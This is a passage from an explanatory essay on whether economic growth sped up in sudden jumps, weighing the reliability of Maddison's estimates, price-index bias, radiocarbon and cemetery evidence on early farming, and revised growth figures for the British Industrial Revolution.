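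Total GDP changes so little because most early growth was in population, which makes the population figures more important than the income figures. Economists usually take population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Timothy Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) argues that, for most countries, the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses, as are many later ones. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred the size of a population from their view of how the economy was doing, so using those figures as evidence of economic growth is circular. Maddison had better sources for some large countries but drew on the atlas for many others.

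### The defence

Maddison's defenders do not claim that his early numbers are accurate. Bolt and van Zanden wrote in their 2013 paper that he deliberately published figures without a solid basis, expecting other scholars to disagree and do the work to prove him wrong. Many did, and the country studies behind the new releases exist partly because of his guesses. In their OECD chapter, the two write that historians rarely have every piece of the jigsaw but often have enough to get a good picture.

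Bolt and van Zanden checked Maddison's guesses against the new studies. The estimates for 1820 changed little, including the large income gap between western Europe and Asia, but the path up to 1820 changed more. With Maddison's figures for western Europe, $771 per head in 1500 and about $1,200 in 1820, growth per head was 0.14% a year. With the newer figures, $1,200 in 1500 and nearly $1,400 in 1820, it was about 0.05%. If growth after 1820 was 1% a year, the ratio of later to earlier growth rises from about 7 to about 21.

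Clark was right on this point, since medieval Europeans were richer than Maddison thought and their incomes grew more slowly. The defence is convincing for countries with real records, such as England since the thirteenth century and Holland since the sixteenth, but much less so for the world totals before 1500. A guess can be useful because it leads to good research, but it is still a guess. Broadberry, who sympathises with Maddison's approach, noted that some economists have used the data "in ways for which the data were never designed".

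### What an error does to a growth rate

Suppose the estimate of output at one end of a period is wrong by a factor of k. Over t years, the growth rate is then wrong by about:

error in growth rate = ln(k) / t

A twofold error in estimated output at one end of a 1,000-year period changes the annual growth rate by 0.07 percentage points (0.693 / 1,000). That is about five times Maddison's growth rate of 0.013% for AD 1 to 1000. A 10% error over 50 years changes the rate by 0.19 points (0.0953 / 50).

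The next table applies such errors to three of the jumps in Maddison's figures.

| Jump | Supposed error | Growth before | Growth after | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1000 | none | 0.013% | 0.15% | about 12 |
| | output in AD 1 was half as large | 0.08% | 0.15% | 1.8 |
| | output in AD 1 was twice as large | −0.06% | 0.15% | undefined |
| 1820 | none | 0.32% | 0.93% | 2.9 |
| | output in 1820 was 10% higher | 0.35% | 0.74% | 2.1 |
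| | output in 1820 was 10% lower | 0.29% | 1.14% | 4.0 |
| 1913 | none | 0.58% | 3.0% | 5.2 |
| | output in 1500 was half as large | 0.75% | 3.0% | 4.0 |
| | output in 1500 was twice as large | 0.41% | 3.0% | 7.3 |

The jump at AD 1000 is not evidence that growth sped up. The jump at 1913, which ARK Invest uses, would remain even with a twofold error in the estimates, because growth afterwards was so fast and the period before it was so long. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of periods, which better data would not fix.

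An error in the estimate for a year where two periods meet, such as 1820, distorts the two growth rates in opposite directions. If the 1820 estimate is too low, growth before 1820 looks too slow and growth afterwards looks too fast, so part of the apparent jump comes from the error.

Some historians grade their series by likely error, using a scheme from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. "Firm" figures are within 5% of the true value, "good" ones within 5–15% and "rough" ones within 15–25%, while "conjectures" may be off by more. Broadberry reports these grades for GDP estimates from three countries. The Dutch estimates are rough for 1347–1510, good for 1510–1650 and firm for 1650–1750. The Chinese estimates are good from the tenth century and firm from 1690, and the Japanese estimates are conjectures until 1150.

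Those are well-studied countries. "Rough" seems a fair description of the world total for 1820, even allowing for errors in different countries that cancel out. An error of 20% either way in that total would put the jump ratio at 1820 anywhere between 1.5 and 5.5, so the data cannot show whether the jump was three-to-fivefold.

The grades may be too generous. Van Zanden and Bolt pointed out that each grade describes how well a series measures its own subject. A population series may be accurate to within 5% as a count of people and still be a terrible guide to textile output. The Maddison Project had already dropped error margins by 2013 because, as Bolt and van Zanden explained, they look objective but rest on subjective judgements. The project instead labels each estimate by where it came from.

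Where yearly data exist, Van Zanden and Bolt recommend fitting a trend through all the years, so that no single bad figure decides the result. The estimates for Holland, for example, show GDP per head rising 24.2% from 1546 to 1547, which nobody believes as a measure of growth. The fitted trend gives steady growth of about 0.2% a year per head from 1348 to 1807, while comparing only the 1590s with the early 1800s gives almost no growth. The method cannot be used for the world series, which has only six points before 1850.

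### New and better goods

Even with perfect records of what people bought and sold, growth would be hard to measure. To compare output in different years, statisticians divide spending by a price index, and price indexes handle new goods badly. An index can correctly track the price of candles from year to year, and later the prices of kerosene and electricity, but it misses the saving when a household switches from candles to kerosene or from kerosene to light bulbs.

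The economist William Nordhaus measured this gap for light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). Light is a good test case because people have always wanted much the same thing from it and a meter can measure it. He ran experiments on the early technologies, including one with sesame oil in an ancient Roman lamp.

Nordhaus measured light in units of 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 100-watt incandescent bulb gives off in 45 minutes. A Babylonian worker around 1750 BC had to work about 41 hours to buy that much light. A worker using tallow candles in 1800 needed about 5.4 hours, and one using a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992 needed less than half a second. Nordhaus estimated that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or about 3.6 percentage points a year.

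If people spend 1% of their income on light, correcting the error adds only about 0.04 percentage points a year to GDP growth. The total effect depends on how many other goods have similar errors. In 1996 a commission advising the US Senate, led by the economist Michael Boskin, estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. New goods and better quality accounted for 0.6 of that.

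Whether this error hides jumps in growth or creates them depends on when it was largest. If it understated growth by the same amount in every period, correcting it makes the jump ratios smaller. For example, if measured growth rose from 0.5% to 2%, the ratio is four. If true growth was one percentage point higher throughout, it rose from 1.5% to 3%, a ratio of two.

The error was probably small before 1800, when people bought mostly food, cloth and fuel that changed slowly, and grew once new products began to arrive in large numbers. If so, correcting it makes the jump in growth bigger. DeLong made such a correction, inspired by Nordhaus, and assumed that income per head has risen four times as much since 1800 as the usual figures show. Over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 and nothing to growth before.

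Such a correction can be taken literally only up to a point. Maddison's average world income in 1820 is $667. A quarter of that is about $170, well below the $250 to $300 that Bolt and van Zanden consider the minimum for survival. People in 1820 evidently survived, so the correction cannot mean that they ate a quarter as much as the usual figures imply. It measures what the later variety of goods is worth to people now, which is a real gain but harder to express as a single number than a harvest.

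### Did bad measurement cause the slowdown after 2004?

Economists have tested the idea most thoroughly on the recent slowdown in American productivity growth. Output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3% a year over the following decade. Some technologists and economists suspected that the slowdown was an illusion, because statisticians were missing the benefits of smartphones, search engines and free software.

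In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf agreed that official price indexes miss much of the improvement in computers and communications equipment. But the indexes also missed it before 2004, when American factories made more of that equipment. Suppose the error was 5 percentage points a year when the industry was 3% of the economy, and 8 points when it was 1%. Correcting it would add 0.15 points to annual growth in the first period but only 0.08 in the second, even though the error was larger. Their actual corrections made the slowdown in output per hour slightly larger than in the official figures.

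People benefit from free services such as web search and social media mostly in their own unpaid time, which GDP has never counted. Byrne and colleagues argued that these gains do not show that businesses were becoming more productive, and that they were also too small to make up for the losses from the slowdown.

Chad Syverson, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), calculated how much output the official figures would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. If productivity growth had continued at its earlier pace, Americans would have produced about $2.7 trillion more in 2015 than those figures show. Estimates of what the internet and related technologies are worth to their users fall far short of that. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the size of the slowdown had no relation to how much digital technology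 a country made or used.

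## Did farming speed up growth?

No one can estimate incomes for the millennia when farming began, so writers who count farming as the first jump in growth measure that jump by population growth. Population is a reasonable substitute because, before modern times, better technology mostly increased population rather than income per person.

The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population. If a better plough raises harvests, families eat better, have more children and lose fewer of them. The extra people have to live off the same land, so each additional worker adds less food than the one before, and income per head falls until births and deaths balance again. The population is then larger, but its standard of living is the same as before. Economists call an economy that works this way Malthusian.

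In the simplest version of the model, with a fixed amount of land:

output = A × N^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, N is population and β is land's share of output. Income per head is then A × N^(−β), and if it always returns to the same level:

population growth = technology growth / β

If β is one half, technology that improves by 0.02% a year raises population by 0.04% a year. Income per head does not change, so total GDP also grows by 0.04% a year. In a Malthusian economy, a jump in population growth is therefore also a jump in total GDP growth.

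Real economies fit the Malthusian model unevenly. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, compared four European countries after the Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century. In Italy, incomes rose while people were scarce and fell again once the population recovered, as Malthus would have expected. In Spain, incomes did not rise at all, apparently because the country had so few people that it lost its trading networks. British and Dutch incomes stayed up even after the population recovered. Still, changes in income before 1700 were small compared with the growth of world population since farming began, so population is the better guide to economic growth over that period.

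### How large was the jump?

*Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites a common estimate by the anthropologist Mark Cohen that population grew by 0.001–0.003% a year in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago. The estimated rate is a hundred times higher for the Holocene, the warm period since then.

A hundredfold jump, which is far outside Wood's range, cannot be right for the Holocene as a whole because it implies growth of at least 0.1% a year. The world had perhaps 5 to 20 million people at the end of the Pleistocene. Even 5 million people growing at 0.1% a year would have become more than 600 billion by 1800, when the actual population was about one billion. Growing from 5 to 20 million to one billion takes an average of 0.033–0.045% a year, which is 11 to 45 times the Pleistocene rate.

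That is still well above fivefold, but the starting rate was very close to zero, and growth rose by about 0.04 percentage points. The early rate is also an average over a very long period that included ice ages and near-extinctions, so it does not show how fast the population grew in any particular millennium.

The cause of the rise is harder to establish. Cohen compares the periods before and after the end of the last ice age, which brought a warmer and steadier climate as well as the conditions for farming. Separating the effect of climate from that of farming requires evidence from people who had the new climate but did not farm.

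### The radiocarbon test

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) compares the population growth of foragers in what is now Wyoming and Colorado with that of early European farmers.

The researchers used radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population. Living things take in carbon, a tiny part of which is radioactive and decays at a known rate after they die. This lets a laboratory date charcoal from a hearth or a bone from a rubbish heap. More people leave more hearths and rubbish, so the number of dated objects from a given century should rise and fall with the population.

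The team started with 7,986 dates and dropped 86 that had errors of more than 300 years. Because each remaining date is uncertain, they spread it over the calendar years in which the object could have originated, giving each year a probability. They then added up the probabilities from all the dates. The height of the resulting curve shows the population's relative size in each year, not the number of people. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of a straight line fitted to the curve is the growth rate.

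Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, these foragers grew by 0.041% a year, with a statistical error of 0.003 points. That is fast enough for a population to double about every 1,700 years. Earlier studies using the same method also found long-run rates of about 0.04% in Australia, where people foraged, and in Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm. For North America as a whole, the rate was 0.05%, with no lasting change when farming arrived. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise long-run growth, and that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, must have set the rate. The anthropologist Robert Bettinger found the comparison compelling in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016).

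### What the test assumes

Old remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so the number of dated objects rises towards the present even if the population never changes. Zahid and colleagues divided their curve by a formula for these losses:

expected remains at t years ago = constant × (t + 2,176)^(−1.39)

According to this formula, a constant population would leave about 2.4 times as many surviving remains from 6,000 years ago as from 13,000 years ago. Without the correction, the growth rate is 0.053% instead of 0.041%. A moderate error in the formula therefore couldn't hide a tenfold difference between farmers and foragers, but it could easily hide a difference of a quarter, especially if remains survive better in one region than in another.

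The method also assumes that each person leaves about the same number of datable objects in every period, which is doubtful when people change how they live. Foragers who move camp several times a year leave many small hearths, while farmers leave houses, pits and burnt grain. Archaeologists also choose what to date, and they often focus on the first farms in a region. It is hard to tell which direction these errors bias the results overall.

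Zahid and colleagues offered an independent check. *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) uses HYDE for its population estimates, a database that reconstructs population and farmland back to 12,000 years ago without counting radiocarbon dates. HYDE's world totals give growth of 0.043% a year up to 2,000 years ago. This support is weaker than it looks because HYDE's makers put the error on their prehistoric figures at 100%, and such long reconstructions usually rest on assumptions for the early periods.

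The most serious objection comes from Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* Counts of recent foragers have found much faster growth, such as 1.4% a year among the Agta of the Philippines, 1.6% among the Hadza of Tanzania and 2% among the Ache of Paraguay. At such rates a band of 100 would grow to billions in less than 2,000 years, so spells of growth must have alternated with crashes. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland show this pattern from the 1550s onwards. Their numbers grew by 1–3% a year in good times and collapsed in one region between 1645 and 1655, amid reports of scarce game and hunger.

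Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether the radiocarbon method could recover such a history by drawing 5,000 dates from a simulated population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years. The resulting curve followed the long-run average and showed almost none of the booms and crashes.

The simulation weakens Zahid and colleagues' inferences about births and deaths more than their comparison of growth rates. The claim that farming made growth jump is about averages over thousands of years, which radiocarbon curves do capture.

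But Tallavaara and Jørgensen also argue that forager populations cannot long exceed what wild plants and animals can support. If so, forager populations grew after the ice age because the land was becoming more productive, and their growth had to stop when the land stopped improving. The Wyoming and Colorado curve did level off about 6,000 years ago and later fell, though the curve for North America as a whole did not. Farmers can keep raising the yield of their land. Equal growth for 7,000 years is therefore good evidence that farming did not produce a sudden lasting jump, but poor evidence that foragers could have kept up with farmers until 1700.

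### Surges where farming arrived

Cemeteries provide the best evidence on the other side. In a growing population, each generation is larger than the one before, so children and teenagers make up a larger share of both the living and the dead. Archaeologists divide the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 by the number aged 5 and over, a ratio that *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates* calls a good predictor of growth and fertility. Chance can distort the ratio badly in small cemeteries.

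Bocquet-Appel (2011), in *When the world's population took off*, reported that this share rose abruptly when people took up farming, and estimated that women had about two more births each. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, Bocquet-Appel's work drew on 200 cemeteries, and the estimate for the Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, was a rise from 4.5 to 10 births per woman.

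Two more births would have had a huge effect if nothing else had changed. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, with the death rates of recent foragers, 4.11 births per woman are needed for growth of 0.04% a year. A useful approximation for the effect of a change in births is:

change in growth rate = ln(new births / old births) / mothers' average age at birth

With 6.11 births and an average age of 25, this gives ln(6.11 / 4.11) / 25, or about 1.6% a year. A village of 100 people growing that fast would have a billion descendants in about a thousand years, so deaths must have risen too, or births must have fallen back. Prehistoric births and deaths were also finely balanced, since raising births from 4.11 to 4.15 is enough to double growth from 0.04% to 0.08%.

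*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarises Bocquet-Appel's theory, which has two stages. First, cereals and settled life increased births, and population grew by 1–2% a year. Then infections, contaminated water and food, shorter breastfeeding and a poorer diet increased deaths until growth stopped.

Radiocarbon dates from Europe fit this theory fairly well. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found faster population growth after farming arrived in both cemetery and radiocarbon data, and a significant correlation between the two. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a boom in most regions after the first farmers came, a decline within a few hundred years, and then further booms and busts around a rising trend. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological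 data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* dates the start of growth to 8,100 years ago and the peak to 7,500 years ago, followed by about a thousand years of decline.

Pollen gives a check that does not depend on how many objects archaeologists have dated. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, much as it did after the Black Death. This regrowth suggests that people had abandoned fields and pastures. The paper reports similar regrowth a little earlier in southern Sweden and Denmark.

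Not everyone accepts that the early booms ended in collapse. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* used estimates of settlement and found no steep fall in population after the first farmers in central Europe and southern Scandinavia. In the south-east, it found a decline, but much later than Bocquet-Appel's theory predicts. It links a large population increase around 3000 BC to the wheel, the wagon and the plough.

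### How a surge can leave the average unchanged

The surges and the steady 0.04% are compatible. Imagine two regions that both start with 10,000 people. In one, foragers increase by 0.04% a year for 4,000 years and reach about 50,000. In the other, people take up farming and increase by 1% a year for 200 years, reaching 73,000. Disease and exhausted soil then halve their number, and slow growth over the remaining centuries brings it up to 50,000. Both regions have the same average growth over the 4,000 years, although the second grew 25 times as fast as the first for 200 of them.

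On this reading, farming had a level effect in each place, a one-off rise in the number of people the land could feed. Such one-off rises can still add up to a long period of growth when a technology spreads slowly. Suppose farming let the average piece of land feed 30 times as many people as foraging did (an illustrative number) and took 8,000 years to spread across the world. Its spread would make world population grow by an average of 0.04% a year, even if farming methods never improved.

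Freeman, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations*, propose a similar pattern for the last 12,000 years. In their account, innovations that let people produce more carbohydrates set off waves of growth, but the gains from each innovation run out, often leaving the population vulnerable to a large decline.

Because farming spread slowly, growth in the world's population also did not jump suddenly. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* dates sudden shifts in radiocarbon curves to about 10,440 years ago in the Middle East, 6,390 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 4,500 in South America. In each case, the population had begun to rise between 1,500 and 2,700 years before the shift. The change came faster in Japan, where *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* found a considerable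 shift in the growth rate on the southern island of Kyushu about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming.

In some places, population growth may have come first and led to farming. Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes how Elic Weitzel and Brian Codding used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct populations in North America. In the east of the continent, the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and grew rapidly until 5,200 years ago, but people there domesticated plants only about 5,000 years ago. A crowded population has good reason to start planting, so a correlation between farming and growth does not show that farming caused the growth.

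Genetic evidence has not settled the question. Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, used DNA from more than 1,700 people in 20 populations to look for past changes in population size. Most of the changes they found were much older than farming. Because they consider the archaeological evidence of growth strong, they did not conclude that farming had no effect. The result may be due more to the limits of the genetic method than to a lack of growth.

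### From the first farms to 1700

Farming societies eventually grew faster than 0.04% a year, but only after a long time and not steadily. Maddison's figures show the clearest acceleration of the farming era after AD 1000, some ten thousand years after farming began, although his early estimates are too rough to prove it.

Within that long record there were also sustained periods when population and living standards rose together, towns grew and technology improved. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, called these periods efflorescences, or flowerings. Examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. Goldstone was arguing against the view that there had been only stagnation and crises before the rise of the West.

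Rome and Song China fit the description too. Incomes in Roman Italy were perhaps double Maddison's minimum before the western empire broke up in the fifth century. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), ironmakers in northern China widely used coke to smelt iron, about seven hundred years before Abraham Darby did so in England. If Broadberry's estimate of Chinese income in 1000 and Maddison's figure of $600 a head for 1820 are right, the Chinese were 40% poorer in 1820 than in 1000, although their population had grown several times larger.

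The Dutch case has the best numbers. According to Broadberry and Wallis, total factor productivity in Holland grew by 0.64% a year from 1540 to 1620, faster than in Britain at any time in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. Over those 80 years, productivity rose by two thirds. It then fell sharply until 1665 and barely grew afterwards, so by 1800 there was no upward trend left. Someone who had lived through the boom might well have thought that growth had permanently sped up.

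### Slow growth or cancelled growth?

An average near zero could mean that an economy crept forward a little every year, or that it grew and shrank by similar amounts. Broadberry and Wallis separated the two with a simple identity:

average growth = (share of years with growth × average rate in those years) + (share of years with decline × average rate in those years)

In Britain between 1700 and 1750, GDP per head grew in 52% of years, by an average of 2.85%, and fell in the other 48%, by an average of 2.78%. The years of growth added 1.48 percentage points to the average annual rate and the years of decline subtracted 1.33, leaving growth of 0.15% a year. Before the nineteenth century, GDP per head in Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain rose in about as many years as it fell.

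Some of this movement comes from weather, since harvests often fell by 10 or 20% in a bad year and recovered in the next, and some comes from errors in yearly estimates, which produce false booms followed by false slumps. Longer episodes are more informative. Between 1348 and 1870, Italy had more runs of three or more years of growth than Britain or the Netherlands, but the two northern countries pulled ahead because they had fewer runs of decline. Their incomes rose over the long term, while those of Italy and Spain fluctuated without a trend until the nineteenth century.

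Income per head, then, grew little on average mostly because its rises and falls cancelled out, though it rose slowly around the North Sea. Population also crashed at times, but it recovered and reached new highs, and its growth accounted for almost all the growth in world output before 1700.

This affects any jump ratio that uses the farming era as its baseline. Suppose income per head grows by 1% a year for a century and then shrinks by 0.9% a year for the next. The average over the two centuries is about 0.05% a year. If income then grows at 1% a year without falling back, the jump ratio is about 20, but only because the bad years have stopped, since income grows no faster in good years than before. New machines don't obviously explain that change, because Song China smelted iron with coke and still declined. Broadberry and Wallis attribute it mainly to political stability and the institutions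 behind it.

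## Was the British Industrial Revolution a sudden jump?

Britain is the best place to look for a jump in growth caused by machines, because it industrialised first and kept unusually good records. Its growth rate eventually rose and stayed higher, but economic historians have argued for sixty years about how large the rise was, how quickly it came and whether it began with the factories.

### Deane and Cole's sharp rise

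Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first full set of estimates in their 1962 book *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*. In their figures, output per head after 1785 grew at more than three times its average rate earlier in the eighteenth century. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, calculated that, on their figures, output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831, or about 0.9% a year.

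Deane and Cole had few direct records of eighteenth-century output, so they used other data to estimate it. In *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, a review of their book, the economic historian Knick Harley explained that population supplied the main trend for farming and services, which together made up nearly three quarters of their output index. For industries that traded abroad, they used the combined value of imports and exports. Population growth sped up in the 1740s and foreign trade in the 1780s, so the index sped up both times. Deane and Cole then attributed the faster growth to population and trade, which Harley thought came close to circular reasoning.

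Estimates in another chapter of the same book fit badly with a sharp rise. Textile output grew by only a third between 1770 and 1800 on these estimates, while the index for manufacturing as a whole more than doubled. Textiles included cotton, the most famous growth industry of the age, so the index very probably overstates manufacturing growth.

Deane and Cole estimated early nineteenth-century incomes in the pounds of the day, then adjusted them with a price index that Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, called inappropriate. Prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars, and an index that exaggerates the fall also exaggerates real growth. For example, if money incomes rise by 10% while prices fall by 20%, real output grows by about 38%. If the index instead shows prices falling by 35%, real output appears to grow by about 69%.

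### How much should cotton count?

Each industry's growth counts toward national growth in proportion to its share of the economy, so an industry growing at 10% a year adds 0.5 percentage points if its share is 5%, and 2 points if its share is 20%. Everyone agrees that cotton grew extremely fast, but there is dispute about how large its share was.

The standard index of British industrial output, by the economist Walther Hoffmann, gave cotton and iron too much weight. Its data covered only 56% of industry, and Hoffmann scaled every weight up in proportion until they added to 100%. This assumed that cotton and iron made up the same share of the missing 44%. According to *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010), it in effect doubled their weight. In the early 1980s, Harley and Nicholas Crafts independently noticed the mistake and corrected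 it by leaving cotton and iron at their actual weights and scaling up only the other industries.

Suppose, for illustration, that cotton and iron are 10% of industry and grow by 8% a year, while the other recorded industries are 46% and grow by 1%. Scaling the recorded industries up to 100% gives cotton and iron a weight of 18%, and industry then grows by about 2.3% a year. If their weight stays at 10%, industry grows by 1.7%.

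Slower growth also implies that the British economy was larger to begin with, because historians broadly agree on its size in the middle of the nineteenth century. Crafts's 1985 book estimated that output per head rose by 29% between 1760 and 1831, whereas Deane and Cole had estimated 87%. If both estimates end at the same income, people in 1760 were about 45% richer than Deane and Cole had thought (1.87 / 1.29 = 1.45). Wrigley pointed out that the interesting question is then how Britain had become so rich before the Industrial Revolution.

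### Fifty years of shrinking estimates

The next table lists estimates of total GDP growth in the order they were made. It includes Deane and Cole's work through Feinstein's 1981 rates, which relied on it. Crafts and Harley published a joint revision in 1992, and Broadberry and van Leeuwen then produced the first annual series. The last row comes from *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, the 2015 book by Broadberry and four colleagues. The start and end dates differ by a year or so between rows.

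| Estimate | 1700–60 | 1760–80 | 1780–1801 | 1760–1801 | 1801–30 | Jump ratio at 1801 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein (1981), using Deane and Cole | – | – | – | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| Crafts (1985) | 0.69% | – | 1.32% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 0.69% | 0.64% | 1.38% | 1.0% | 1.90% | 1.9 |
| Broadberry and van Leeuwen | 0.63% | 0.81% | 1.54% | 1.2% | 1.69% | 1.4 |
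| Broadberry and colleagues (2015) | 0.67% | 0.85% | 1.48% | 1.2% | 1.62% | 1.4 |

Revised estimates have reduced the jump in growth at 1801 from a factor of two and a half to less than one and a half. Cotton and prices explain the early part of that fall, but the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 comes from farming. Crafts had inferred farm output from people's incomes and food prices, and found that it grew by only 0.13% a year between 1760 and 1780. Broadberry and van Leeuwen counted what farms produced and found 0.74%. Farming was about a quarter of the economy, so this adds 0.16 points to GDP growth, nearly the whole difference between the two series. After 1801 the correction lowers farm output growth from 1.18% to 0.45% a year, and GDP growth by about 0.2 points.

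Newer research lowered estimates of productivity growth even more than estimates of output growth. Crafts compared the newer figures with those from the early 1980s. For 1801–30, estimated growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.3% a year to 0.19%, and estimated growth in output per unit of labour fell from 1.3% to 0.29%. Crafts thought slow growth unsurprising, since dramatic change affected only a small part of the economy and steam power contributed almost nothing before 1830.

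Part of this revision comes from counting hours of work instead of workers, and Crafts warned that the figures for hours are not very reliable. Hans-Joachim Voth, in *The Longest Years*, used witnesses' accounts of how they spent their time to estimate that people worked considerably longer in 1800 than in 1760. If he is right, output per hour fell over those forty years.

### What the revised figures might miss

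In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that the revised growth rates rest on good records for only a few industries and on guesses for the others. Workshop trades that left few statistics could have changed a great deal through better hand tools, new products and a finer division of labour, with women and children doing much of the work. National averages also understate change in the regions where it was fastest.

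The objection about unrecorded trades is fair, but they could have only a limited effect on estimated growth. Industry was about 35% of the economy, and the trades missing from Hoffmann's figures were 44% of industry, or about 15% of GDP. If those trades grew one percentage point a year faster than Crafts and Harley assumed, GDP growth would be 0.15 points higher. To bring growth in 1801–30 from 1.7% back to the old 2.7%, they would have had to grow about six and a half points a year faster for three decades. Ordinary workshops would then have grown at something like the pace of the cotton industry. Weak figures for services leave some further room for error.

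Berg and Hudson are probably right about regions, and the national figures do not contradict them. An area that makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 5% a year adds only a quarter of a point to national growth, however much that growth changes the lives of the people there. Growth in industry as a whole also rose more sharply than growth in the economy. In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's series, industrial output grew by 0.49% a year in 1700–60 and 2.59% in 1801–30, a jump ratio of 5.3. Over the same periods, GDP growth rose from 0.63% to 1.69% a year, a ratio of 2.7.

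In 1997 the economist Peter Temin proposed a different test, based on trade. Suppose a worker in any country can make either 10 yards of cloth or 10 buttons a day, and British cotton workers then learn to make 20 yards. British wages rise, say to one and a half times the foreign wage. British cloth now costs 25% less than foreign cloth, but British buttons cost 50% more. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have exported cotton and iron and imported its other manufactures. Instead, Britain kept exporting a wide range of other manufactures well into the nineteenth century. Temin concluded that productivity had risen across most of industry, as the traditional view held.

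Harley and Crafts answered in 2000 with a computer model of the whole economy. In the model, Britain's population grows quickly but its farmland does not, so it has to import more food. It pays for the food by exporting many kinds of manufactured goods, including some that British workers make no more efficiently than before. The export figures are then compatible with progress in only a few industries. Temin disputed the model in a published response. The model also relies on British farming failing to keep up with population growth. As Voth observed, this suggests that Harley and Crafts may have to tone down their earlier praise of farming's contribution to growth.

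Later evidence partly supports Temin. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts used new findings that far more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed in the 1980s. More of the later rise in industrial output therefore came from growth in output per worker, and less from growth in the number of workers. Crafts's revised estimate of growth in output per industrial worker is higher than his 1980s estimate, though still lower than the estimate that preceded it. The trade test can show that productivity rose outside cotton and iron, but not by how much.

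### Separating productivity from plague

All the estimates discussed so far start by adding up output. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) instead uses wages and population, which are among the best-recorded numbers in English history before 1870.

Wages alone would be a terrible guide to productivity. Between 1300 and 1450, plague and other diseases cut England's population by half. The survivors each had more land to work, so their real wages rose a great deal even though farming methods were much the same. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. Bouscasse and colleagues needed a way to subtract these swings, and started from a simple relation:

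ln wage = constant + ln productivity − α × ln population

Here α measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. An ordinary statistical fit would give a misleading α, because higher productivity raises wages and, through them, population. The Black Death avoids this problem because it arrived in 1348 for reasons unrelated to English productivity, so any change in wages just afterwards should reflect the loss of people. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level.

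The comparison gives an α of 0.70. Productivity growth is then easy to work out:

productivity growth = wage growth + 0.70 × population growth

If population grows by 10% and wages stay flat, productivity must have risen by about 7%, because wages would otherwise have fallen. Wages and population were both almost the same in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity had not grown in between. After 1630 both rose together, so productivity must have been rising too.

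This also offers an explanation for Engels' pause, the puzzle that real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although the country was industrialising. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the fall to a fast-growing population on limited land, which cancelled out the gains.

The simple version of the model gives zero productivity growth before 1600, 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, and 19% a decade afterwards. That nearly fivefold jump would support the old view of a sudden Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues then made the model more realistic in two ways.

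Some of the rise in wages came from workers having more equipment, and removing this effect lowers the rates to 3% and 16% a decade.

Bouscasse and colleagues then let land become less important in their model after 1760. Before the steam engine, nearly everything depended on land, which supplied food for people, hay for horses and wood for fuel, but coal reduced that dependence. The researchers measured the change from land rents, which rose only modestly while the numbers of people and machines grew enormously. Rents would have risen far more if land had mattered as much as before. In the model, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before 1760 and by only 0.29% in 1860. With this change, the growth rates are 2% a decade for 1600–1800 and 5% for 1810–60, or roughly 0.2% and 0.5% a year.

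Most of the apparent jump in productivity therefore came from land mattering less. The effect on output is easy to see with a short formula:

output growth = productivity growth + (1 − land's weight) × growth of labour and capital

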